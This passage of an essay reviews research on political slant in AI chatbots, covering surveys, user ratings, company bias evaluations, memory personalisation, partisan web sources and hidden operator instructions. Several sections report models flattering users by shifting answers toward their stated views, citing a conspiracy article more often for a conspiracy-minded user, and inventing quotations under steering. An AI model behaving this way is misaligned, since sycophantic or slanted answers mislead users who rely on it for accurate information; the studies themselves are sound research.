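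Rewording the instructions also changes some answers. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 43 models to answer survey questions as a US voter would, then repeated the questions with five other instructions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if every answer stays the same and 0 if the answers agree no more often than they would by chance. For the 33 models that answered most of the questions every time, kappa averaged about 0.7 when the researchers reworded the instruction or dropped the role-play. It was above 0.6 when they asked the models to answer "as an LLM", though several models then refused to take positions.

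Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that the models' partisan positions don't depend on the wording. That is fair for a lean averaged over many questions, but it applies less well to single answers. If a model's answers divide evenly between "support" and "oppose", a kappa of 0.7 means that about 15% of them change when the wording does.

### Ratings by ordinary users

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured political lean by asking members of the public to judge models' answers. The researchers put 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty, to 24 models from eight companies (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). Raters compared two models' answers at a time without knowing which models had written them (Polarization Research Lab, 2025, *Model Slant dashboard shows how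 American partisans view LLMs*). They said whether one answer, both or neither was biased, and in which direction. A total of 10,007 Americans made 180,126 of these judgments, or about 18 each.

On 18 of the 30 questions, raters from both parties saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. Republicans perceived a leftward slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, but Republicans perceived a stronger one. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI, Elon Musk's company, had the second largest. The average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

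Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reports scores for two of the models, on a scale where negative numbers mean a slant towards the Democrats. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17. Raters saw its answers as slanted towards the Democrats on 27 topics and as unslanted on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02. Raters saw its answers as slanted towards the Democrats on six topics, towards the Republicans on three and towards neither on 21.

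The agreement between the parties is the best evidence in any of these tests that the slant isn't just a matter of perception. Hostile media perception would have led Democrats to see neutral answers as slanted to the right. The result also held in a second round in late summer 2025, which Hall describes in *AI's Political Architecture*. All the major models except Gemini again came out noticeably left-leaning, with Grok now the furthest left.

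The researchers also told the models to take a neutral stance. Raters then saw less slant, rated the answers as better and said they were more likely to use the model. The neutral answers contained more words such as "balance" and "complex".

That success points to a weakness in the method, which is that raters can react to an answer's tone but can't easily see what it leaves out. If an answer cited only four of ten tariff studies, adding a few hedges would probably make it look more neutral, but it would still omit the other six. Hedging can also be wrong. In February 2024, Gemini gave no definite answer when asked whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done more harm to society, and Hall uses this episode to show that neutrality and truth are different goals. Large surveys are also too expensive to repeat for every new model.

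### Counting whose arguments appear

In June 2026, the *Washington Post* tested six models by sorting their answers to 30 political questions into those with only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both. An answer with both counted as balanced. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives these results:

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
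|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers. GPT-5.5 gave only right-leaning arguments in just one answer. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but its answers leaned left more often than right. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab promotes as built on conservative principles, leaned left.

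These figures depend heavily on the instructions given with the questions. The *Post* told the models to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade level, and not to give "the essay" a title. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a replication that used two of the models and removed these conditions step by step. The table shows the replication's figures for answers with only left-leaning arguments.

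| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s instructions | close to the *Post*'s 80% | 38% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No added instructions | 34% | 9% |
| No added instructions or fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The last row includes only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the answer the *Post* assigned to the left and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the one it assigned to the right. One of the excluded questions asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Most Republicans oppose this too, so a model that simply said no was not really taking the Democrats' side. Only Gemini offered an argument for conquest, which made its answer more balanced under the *Post*'s method.

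The replication shows convincingly that a model has no fixed rate of one-sided answers, since the same model's rate was 80% under one set of conditions and 16% under another. But the *Post*'s conditions are still relevant to users. Few people ask a chatbot for 30 words at a ninth-grade level, but a spoken reply or a summary above search results may be nearly as short, and may have room for only one side's case.

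### One answer with two scores

Even without a word limit, counting arguments can miss a slant that other methods detect. Suppose someone asks whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. The model replies that supporters of the death penalty see it as justice for victims' families and a deterrent to murder, while opponents point to wrongful convictions. It then concludes that the risk of executing an innocent person makes abolition the stronger position.

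This answer is balanced under the *Post*'s method because it contains arguments from both sides, but under Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's method, many raters would probably call it left-slanted because it recommends abolition. Many raters said the same of an Alibaba model's answer, which argued for abolition and left out victims' families and deterrence. They rated a Google model's answer as neutral when it gave strong arguments for both sides and concluded only that the states remain divided.

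Answers often give both sides' arguments and still favor one side. In the replication, GPT-5.5 gave both sides' arguments in 81% of its answers once the extra instructions and fringe questions were removed. Two newer models then rescored the same answers for whether they favored one side, and found some preference for the left in 73%. Because these shares add up to 154%, at least 54% of the answers were balanced by the *Post*'s standard and left-leaning by the stricter one. Claude Opus 4.8 gave both sides' arguments every time, but 29.5% of its answers still showed some preference for the left.

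A model that gives both sides may therefore still have a lean. The stricter scoring also needs careful interpretation, because "some preference" can be slight. When the same models rated the overall position of each answer, they rated 67% of GPT-5.5's answers left of centre but only 10.5% solidly left. They rated 81% of Claude's answers even-handed.

### Questions from opposite sides

The companies' own tests measure whether a model treats users with opposing politics alike. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a set of about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal one to an emotionally charged conservative one. In the neutral version on immigration, the user asks about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the charged liberal version, the user asks why the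 country is funding "racist border militarization", and in the charged conservative version, the user says that the country is being invaded.

OpenAI used GPT-5 thinking, one of its own models, to grade the answers from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint for reasons that go beyond factual disagreement;
- amplifying the political stance in the user's question;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
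- stressing one legitimate view, or leaving others out, when the user hasn't asked for only one side;
- refusing a political question without a valid reason.

A score of zero would mean perfect objectivity, but even the ideal answers OpenAI wrote as examples didn't score zero. Among the older models, o3's worst score was 0.138 and GPT-4o's was 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Answers to neutral and mildly slanted questions were close to objective. Charged questions produced moderate bias, and liberal ones produced more of it than conservative ones.

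Peter Greene, a former teacher, objects in Curmudgucation's *Can They Fix Chatbot Bias?* that a slanted version of a question is a different question, so the answers shouldn't be identical. OpenAI allows the tone to change, but the objection has some merit because the content may need to change too. Someone who asks why the army isn't guarding the border needs to hear about the legal limits on using the army, which an answer about children seeking asylum can leave out.

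OpenAI's score has a bigger drawback for users trying to correct for slant, because it doesn't show which way a model leans. A model that flattered liberal and conservative users equally would score poorly despite having no lean.

OpenAI also applied the test to real use and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. That total includes nonpolitical responses such as recipes and computer code, but even if only 5% of queries are political, the low end of the range that Jonathan Nagler found, the share could be no more than 0.2% of political answers. The company Forum AI put over 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and found that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). This combined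 figure counts a wrong date or a weak source as a failure, so it doesn't measure lean either.

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test that uses paired prompts, two versions of one request worded from opposing political sides. Anthropic sent six models 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. The prompts included requests for persuasive essays, stories, jokes, opinions and assessments of the evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded each pair of answers. A pair counted as even-handed if both answers were similarly helpful, with comparable depth and strength of evidence, so a pair would fail if one side got three paragraphs and the other got a few bullet points.

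| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic considers the differences among the top four models too small to matter. The gap between Claude and GPT-5 is also hard to interpret because Claude ran with its usual background instructions, which tell it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic acknowledges that these instructions can noticeably change the scores.

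Many of these paired prompts test instructed slant, the kind a user requests. The model in the death-penalty example could pass them by writing equally good essays for and against abolition, yet still recommend abolition to everyone who asks for its view. A user who wants to correct an ordinary answer needs to know the model's default slant, which appears without being requested.

### Models that grade models

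Hall objects to companies using their own models to judge bias. A grader trained on much the same text as the model it grades may share that model's slant and fail to detect it. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also found that models were poor at predicting which answers people would see as slanted.

Anthropic checked its grader against other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the even-handedness judgments, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. This shows that the models are consistent, but their agreement adds little if they share a slant, because they could make the same errors. Averaging answers from several chatbots has the same problem.

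There is some evidence that language models misjudge the political lean of text. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, had models classify news articles by their politics. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and they correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. The study tested news articles rather than chatbot answers, but a model that made the same errors when grading chatbot answers would distort any score of their lean.

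Graders can also differ over what they are meant to measure. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5's and Claude's even-handedness scores differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, which is unequal treatment to someone who wanted an essay.

Using graders with different leanings partly corrects for the lean of any one grader. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), a comparison of the two encyclopedias' political neutrality, used Claude, Grok and DeepSeek as graders partly for this reason. A sample of human ratings would be a better check, at least on the topics where the models disagree.

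### Millions of writing requests

*IssueBench* (2025) reduces the influence of any one wording by using a huge number of them. It draws on five collections of real conversations between users and language models for 212 political issues, each phrased in three ways, and 3,916 templates for writing requests. A template that asks for a short blog post, for example, can be filled in with tariffs or gun control. Combining every template with every version of every issue gives 2,490,576 prompts.

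*IssueBench* defines issue bias as a consistent tendency to express a particular stance (for, against or neutral) on an issue. This gives a separate measurement for each issue, which is more useful for correcting slant than a single score.

The researchers don't treat neutrality as the goal on every issue, because they would want a model to take a consistent stance on some. That leaves someone else to decide which ones. The method also measures how a model writes on request, which may differ from how it answers questions. A model can write admiring blog posts about a policy for users who seem to want them and still explain the policy's drawbacks to someone who asks. Millions of texts are too many for people to read, so a program has to label the stances, which carries the same risks as any automated grading.

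### What counts as neutral

Even if the answers are typical and the graders accurate, the same model can be rated as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, depending on which position researchers count as neutral.

One possible neutral point is the midpoint between the parties. David Rozado used a version of this approach in a report for the Manhattan Institute, comparing the language of AI systems with that of Republican and Democratic members of Congress. The midpoint is easy to understand, but it moves whenever a party does. Before Donald Trump, most Republicans proudly cited the evidence against tariffs. A model that gave the same answer about tariffs throughout would have moved left on this scale. The midpoint also differs between countries. In most English-speaking countries, many conservatives accept public healthcare systems that would be considered left-wing in the United States.

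Public opinion is another possible standard. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes OpinionQA, a tool that compares models' answers with opinion polls. By that standard, an answer that gives equal weight to both sides of the death penalty debate leans left, because most Americans have supported the penalty for decades.

Aldahoul and colleagues' data show how far apart these two zero points can be. They placed voters and models on a scale where the average strong Democrat is at 0 and the average strong Republican is at 1. The midpoint is 0.5, but the median voter is at about 0.3. A model at 0.4 would therefore be left of the midpoint but right of the median voter.

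The comparison group matters just as much. Aldahoul and colleagues had models vote on 1,221 bills as members of Congress, decide 1,749 cases as Supreme Court justices and answer 46 survey questions as voters.

| Comparison group | Where the models fell |
|---|---|
| Members of Congress | Spread across most of the gap between the parties |
| Supreme Court justices | All to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy |
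| Voters | All on the Democratic side, some further left than the average strong Democrat |

The models' order from liberal to conservative also changed with the task. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative when voting on bills and among the most liberal when answering voters' questions. The reverse was true of Phi 3.5 MoE. Changing the zero point alone would shift every model by the same amount and not change their order, so the tasks must bring out different positions. Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the term "political bias" because it implies a deviation from a neutral position that nobody has defined.

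Expert consensus gives a firmer neutral baseline on questions such as who pays for a tariff, but it can't settle what a state ought to do. Equal treatment, Anthropic's standard, works better for disputes about values because it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. Greene points out that it works badly for disputes about facts, since flat-earth theory, for example, doesn't merit equal treatment. Someone also has to decide which positions deserve equal treatment, and Anthropic's choice of topics reflects current American politics.

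The most useful baseline for correcting an answer is expert consensus on questions of fact and equal treatment on questions of value. Comparing a model with party midpoints or opinion polls can show whose views it resembles, but not how far its answer is from what it should be.

### Whether the lean is just the facts

If the facts on some issues favour the left, an accurate model will look left-leaning on any test that defines the centre by the views of the parties or the public. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* makes this argument about climate change, vaccines and tariffs, where reporting the scientific evidence or expert consensus can sound liberal in America. It cites Fulay and colleagues (2024), who trained reward models (programs that score a language model's answers during training) solely to favour truthful statements. The reward models still tended to lean modestly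 to the left.

When a model's answer is already accurate, correcting for its measured lean would make a reader less accurate. If a model correctly estimates that domestic buyers bear 70% of a tariff's cost, a reader who subtracts six points because the model leans against tariffs ends up six points too low.

But facts can't explain all of the lean. Many of the tests cover conflicts between values. People can agree on how often courts convict the innocent and still disagree about the death penalty. On questions like this, both Democrats and Republicans saw a slant in the models' answers. Aldahoul and colleagues also found that about half of the models' positions on particular issues were further left than the average strong Democrat's, while only about 3% were further right than the average strong Republican's. The facts probably don't support such a lopsided result on issues such as welfare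 and government spending, where much of the disagreement is about priorities.

Aldahoul and colleagues also compared three models before and after tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The models were mostly near the political centre before tuning, and all three were close to the average strong Democrat afterwards. A model gets most of its factual knowledge from the earlier training, so if that knowledge alone produced the lean, the lean should have been visible before tuning.

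This evidence isn't decisive. The untuned models gave a mix of liberal and conservative answers, which could have hidden a lean. Tuning also rewards accuracy, and Fulay and colleagues' result suggests that this can itself move a model to the left.

A better test would separate the two explanations. One commenter on the LessWrong essay proposes giving models evidence and arguments from both the left and the right and checking whether the models follow each side's equally well. Hall and his colleagues plan to test models on questions where the facts are clear. Until someone publishes such results, a measured lean is a more reliable guide to how a model handles values than to how it handles facts.

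### Where the leading models stand

Most models score left of centre on most tests, using nearly every neutral point researchers have tried. Raters from both parties see the lean. It also appeared in the *Post*'s test and, in a milder form, in the LessWrong replication, which used more realistic conditions. The lean is usually moderate when the model can answer at length.

Google's Gemini is the most consistently balanced of the major models. It came closest to neutral in the user ratings, had the highest even-handedness score in Anthropic's test and gave the fewest one-sided answers in the *Post*'s. OpenAI's models are usually further left than Google's and Anthropic's. In the LessWrong replication, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's showed some preference for the left. All three companies have since released newer models, which these tests did not include.

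Test results differ most for Grok. Users rated xAI's models as second furthest left in one round and Grok as furthest left in the next. Aldahoul and colleagues found that Grok models were on average the most conservative of those they tested. In Anthropic's test, Grok 4 was nearly as even-handed as Gemini. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* notes the same split in other studies, with some placing Grok in the left-leaning majority and one finding it the only right-leaning model of eight. Grok's answers may also differ by subject. In the *Post*'s test, it often gave only left-leaning arguments, but it gave only right-leaning ones on trans rights, a subject on which its owner's views are well known.

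DeepSeek's models were close to neutral in the 2025 user ratings, but a newer one gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers to the *Post*. Because both the model and the test were different, the two results can't show whether DeepSeek moved to the left.

Arya's results show how much the method can matter. On the questionnaires in the Brookings study, it was the most conservative of the seven chatbots, and Pew's quiz placed it in the group furthest to the right. When the *Post* asked it to answer in its own words, half of its answers contained only left-leaning arguments. Gab may have changed the model between the two tests. Gab may also have trained Arya to pick conservative options from a list without greatly changing its explanations of issues, which are what most users read.

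## Whether a model's measured lean predicts the answer a user gets

A newspaper reader can correct for slant with a single adjustment because every subscriber receives the same paper and its political line usually changes slowly. Researchers mostly measure a chatbot's lean without giving it any information about the user. The answer a particular user gets also depends on the information the chatbot has about them, the web pages it finds, the wording and language of the question, the current version of the model, and instructions the user can't see. The measured lean predicts the answer less accurately as the influence of these factors grows.

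### What memory does to ChatGPT's answers

Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, the Algorithms+Elections Project measured how ChatGPT's memory of a user's earlier conversations affects its political answers. It recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent each question through the participant's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and who to vote for.

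Two AI models from different companies then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), without knowing which answers used memory. The researchers asked participants about their politics separately and never shared this information with ChatGPT.

With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party, or a little over 0.08 points on the judges' scale, which is six points wide. If a Democrat and a Republican asked the same question, memory would move their answers apart by less than 0.2 points. Users would be unlikely to notice such a small difference and would gain little by correcting for it.

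Memory probably changed some answers by much more than the average. An answer with memory and one without it differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers under the same setting did. A uniform shift of 0.10 would barely increase the differences that already arise by chance, so memory probably moved many answers further than that, some of them away from the user's party. In one example from the project, a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got voting advice that scored 0 with memory off. With memory on, the advice scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. Chance may account for part of that change, and only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers recommended a candidate outright, both with memory on.

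Memory changed the slant most on questions about news. It also made answers 3% shorter and slightly less likely to cite government websites, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project, as quoted by Nieman Lab. The analysis is preliminary, and the researchers warn that the numbers may change. The audit may understate personalisation, because ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. Slant in the AI judges is less of a worry here than in tests of average lean, because a constant slant would cancel out when they compare two answers to the same question.

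### How a model picks up a user's politics

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Models therefore learn to agree with users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. To agree with someone who hasn't stated a view, a model needs some internal representation of that person's politics.

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, tested whether Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small Meta model whose inner workings anyone can inspect, internally represents the party of a text's author. The model has 32 layers, each of which represents text as a list of 4,096 numbers. Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the model and trained a simple classifier at each layer to identify the author's party from those numbers. Classifiers at the earliest layers did little better than chance. At layer 18, the classifier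 scored a random Republican tweet as more Republican than a random Democratic one about 94% of the time.

The classifier also defines a direction from "Democratic" to "Republican" among the layer's numbers. Tam shifted the numbers along this direction while the model answered 150 political prompts. On a prompt about a $15 minimum wage, shifting left made the model cite an Economic Policy Institute study showing higher earnings, while shifting right made it cite a Cato Institute study showing costs to families. Some shifts made the model attribute invented quotations to real politicians. They also changed its advice on where to live, from cities such as Portland and Seattle to Oklahoma City and Omaha, but not its advice on which car to buy.

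This shows that a model can represent partisanship and that the representation can steer its answers. Tam changed the numbers directly and identified the direction from politicians' tweets, so the result doesn't show that a user's own messages trigger the same process. The steering was also unreliable. When pushed to the right, the model still produced arguments against repealing Obamacare, and removing the partisan component left some answers slanted. Larger models may represent partisanship differently.

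### When users state their views

The effect can be much larger when users state their views in the same conversation. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. In most conversations, the user revealed a position over several messages, asked a direct question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for an answer.

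On abortion, GPT-5.5 took positions and moved towards whichever side the user was on. Grok 4.3 moved towards conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. Claude Opus 4.8 gave strongly conservative users its own view 35% of the time and almost never gave it to anyone else. Google's Gemma refused to take a position with any user. All six systems agreed with users about pineapple on pizza, but they were much firmer on questions with a widely accepted answer. Five of the six gave every user the same position on climate change and Nazism.

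A system's agreement with the user can also grow as a conversation goes on. Timoneda had two AI judges place the systems' replies on a scale from 0 (abortion should always be illegal) to 10 (always legal). By the fourth time users stated their view, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal ones. The effect of the user's position on the reply had tripled since the first time.

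These gaps are far larger than the one in the Princeton audit, though the models and scales differ. This is probably because Timoneda's users had just stated their view on the same subject, while the audit relied on hints in ChatGPT's memory from older, mostly unrelated conversations.

Users also can't correct for this kind of agreement by subtracting a published lean. In the tariff example, the slant didn't depend on the reader's first guess. If a chatbot instead moves its answer towards what the user already thinks, its agreement is weak evidence that the user is right.

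### Partisan sites among the sources

When a chatbot searches the web, its answer can take on the slant of the pages it finds. NewsGuard, which issues the credibility shields, tested this with seven chatbots and published the results in Politico on 25 September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), NewsGuard built its election prompts around 12 partisan sites that look like local newspapers, six left-leaning and six right-leaning.

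Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site, but only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text. ChatGPT cited partisan sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%, though each of these two figures is based on about 24 answers.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more during the period, so the imbalance may come from the supply of articles more than from the models. A test of the same models without web search would not show this imbalance.

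NewsGuard sells source ratings, so it has a commercial interest in showing that people need them. It also chose prompts that involved these sites, so 48.2% is not an estimate for election questions in general. An answer can also cite a partisan site for a plain fact without adopting its slant. Still, the missing labels matter because readers can't tell from the sites' names who owns them. The Alaska Independent belongs to American Independent Media, and The Alaska Navigator belongs to One Nation, a Republican-aligned group.

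Huo's NPR report, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026), found that ChatGPT used such sites while Google's products avoided promoting them. ChatGPT cited the network of sites in about half of its responses about competitive House races, 19 in all, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). One of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same Democratic candidate.

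The slant can also come from the right. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, describes the man who controls the Ballot Brief, an AI-built election site, as right-wing. Werdmuller quotes Washington Post tests in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its election answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on nonprofit voter guides, but by the Post's second round of tests it was frequently linking to the Ballot Brief. A user who had learned to trust Claude's sources in the first round would have been wrong to rely on them in the second.

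Ordinary web searches have similar problems. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots failed less often than search engines when asked about false narratives, and cited state-controlled media at mostly similar rates. But a chatbot blends its sources into one answer instead of listing them separately as a search engine does.

Information about the user can affect which sources a chatbot cites. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) gave six models questions about the midterms with the same ten search results each time. One result contained a false claim or conspiracy theory, and the other nine were balanced between left, centre and right. Without any memory of the user, all six models favoured left-leaning publishers in their first three citations. A memory that the user identified as a Republican shifted those citations to the right,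 equivalent to replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about a fifth of answers. A memory that the user identified as a Democrat had no clear effect.

Some of the other memories had larger effects. When the memory named a publisher the user liked, that publisher was 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three citations. When the memory recorded that the user distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election, Claude Opus 5.5 cited the false or conspiratorial article in 54% of answers, up from 24%. OpenAI's models never cited it.

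Hagar's result seems to conflict with the Princeton audit, where memory did not substantially change the sources. Real memories may rarely be so explicit about a user's party or favourite publisher. When the memory in Hagar's test included only an occupation associated with one party, such as college professor or real estate broker, it had no significant effect on the citations.

### Topic and wording

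An average can describe some models better than others. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models in 20 role-play scenarios on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven of them averaged between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −7.81, but its scores had a standard deviation of 30.83, nearly four times that of most other models.

If the scores follow a bell curve, the share of answers that tilt the same way as the average is

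Φ(|lean| / spread)

where Φ is the same function as in the endorsement model and the spread is the standard deviation from one question to the next. For Grok, the result is about 60%, so roughly two answers in five would tilt to the left despite its average. For a model with an average of 19 and a spread of about 8, it is 99%. Knowing which way such a model leans would almost always give the right direction, at least in scenarios like these.

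A model's lean can change with the kind of question it is asked. The research studio Convovo told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races without hedging. GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican 92% of the time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate, which supports that objection. Grok's result is also hard to reconcile with the user ratings and the Post's test, which both placed it on the left.

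Models' general opinions also don't reliably predict their positions on specific proposals. Timoneda cites a 2026 study by Barmettler in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referenda.

### Language and country

Most published tests use English questions about American politics, but a model's answers can differ by language. Timoneda describes research by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. In another study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave significantly different answers about abortion in Polish than in Swedish. Those models are old, so the size of the differences may have changed.

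A model can also treat another country's disputes differently from American ones. In Timoneda's study, users asked about abortion and Catalan independence. Grok answered the abortion question and sided with conservatives, but on Catalonia it answered some users and refused others. A user in Barcelona couldn't predict this inconsistency from a score based on American issues.

### New versions under a familiar name

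Grok is the best-documented case of one product's lean changing. In 2023, after an early audit found that it leaned left, xAI promised to make it more neutral. Timoneda recounts that by 2025 its answers to a fixed set of questions had moved to the right. He also compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer version had stopped accommodating liberals on abortion but still accommodated conservatives. Its average position barely changed, so a single bias score would not have shown the change.

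Other chatbots have changed less. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, describes a 36-week study by Nogueira and colleagues, which found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude drifted slightly to the right, often at new releases. The models also hedged more over time. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put a fixed set of questions to twelve models almost daily. Some answers drifted gradually and others changed abruptly, sometimes without an announced update.

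News may also affect models' answers. Fortune (2025) reported that after Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate in 2024, the models associated Biden less with almost every adjective except "incompetent". The researchers didn't claim that the news caused the change.

Vasilyev's own experiment shows that a chatbot service can change without users knowing. For 30 days in September and October 2026, he had five chatbot configurations score 40 presidential actions twice a day, from −5 (very harmful to the country) to +5 (very beneficial). He found three changes in the services behind them. In one, Mistral's scores became milder and its confidence fell by about a point on a five-point scale, while the interface showed little more than a renamed option. In another, Claude Opus 5 gave far more neutral scores on five days in mid-September, then returned to normal on the day Anthropic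 released Opus 5.5. Anthropic's published instructions for the model hadn't changed.

Apart from such changes, the answers were steady. Except for Mistral, a model's scores 25 days apart usually differed less than those of two companies' models on the same day. Two different configurations judging the same action on the same day disagreed on whether it was good or bad only about 4% of the time. A user who repeats a question in a blank chat can therefore expect much the same judgement from one week to the next, unless the company changes the service.

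Further training can quickly change a model's lean. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) compared versions of an open model, Qwen3, trained further on political content from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model. The Wikipedia version was 13.1 percentage points more likely to adopt a left-wing user's position than a right-wing user's. The Grokipedia version was 1.2 points more likely to adopt the right-wing user's.

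### Instructions the user can't see

Many people use a language model through another company's app or website. That company, the operator, can write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's question. If the operator uses it to tell the model to favour one side, a test of the model's default slant won't detect this instructed slant.

Such instructions can easily outweigh the model's own lean. Timoneda cites a study by Bućan and colleagues in which the persona in the system prompt, not the choice of model, determined the answers to political questionnaires.

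The change to the prompt can be subtle. For *Don't Change My View* (2025), researchers edited the long system prompt that xAI publishes for Grok 4 towards a conservative Christian worldview, keeping its structure and tone. Their auditing method had already detected bias from short, artificial prompts, and the results suggested that it also works on a realistic one. But the researchers had both versions of the prompt, while a user normally has only one version of a service and can't see what its operator wrote. The experiments also don't show how often operators add political instructions.

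### How much of a published lean carries over

In the tariff example, knowing the model's lean of +6 points helped only modestly when the slant on individual questions varied around it with a standard deviation of 8. The table shows how much it helps at different standard deviations, with the other numbers kept the same.

| Spread of the slant | Answers that tilt the same way as the lean | Typical error if the reader knows the lean | Typical error if the reader knows only that slant could go either way |
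|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 98% | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| 8 points | 77% | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| 15 points | 66% | 8.5 | 8.6 |

Knowing the lean reduces the error by more than a fifth when the spread of answers is 3, but makes almost no difference when the spread is 15, even though two-thirds of the answers still tilt in the expected direction. Differences in sources, wording, language, versions and hidden instructions add to this spread.

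A model's measured lean often predicts the direction of slant in a single answer, but usually not its size. Someone who asks most leading chatbots a question about American values, in English and without revealing a view, can reasonably expect any slant to be mildly to the left. ChatGPT's memory seems to make little difference to this on average. The expectation is much less reliable for Grok, for answers that rely on a few web pages, and for services with unknown instructions. It is least reliable when the user has spent the last several messages arguing for one side, because some systems will then move towards that side whatever their average lean.

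The slant of newspapers and broadcasters can also vary between subjects, writers and pages, and a new owner can change a paper's politics, as Rupert Murdoch did after buying the *New York Post* in 1976. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) cites research tracing media bias to readers' demand and owners' choices, both of which can change. Outlets can still be quite predictable, as the *New York Times* was when it endorsed Al Gore.

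The main difference is that variation in an outlet's coverage is public. A news site may choose which stories to show each visitor, but people who open the same article generally read the same text, and they can compare it with last year's coverage. Grokipedia is written by an AI but is closer to a newspaper in this respect. On average, its biographies of Republicans are further to the right than Wikipedia's, while its biographies of Democrats are roughly the same. Applying one correction for slant to the whole encyclopedia would therefore be wrong for many pages, but researchers could discover that because everyone can read them.

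## Whether users notice slant, and whether noticing protects them

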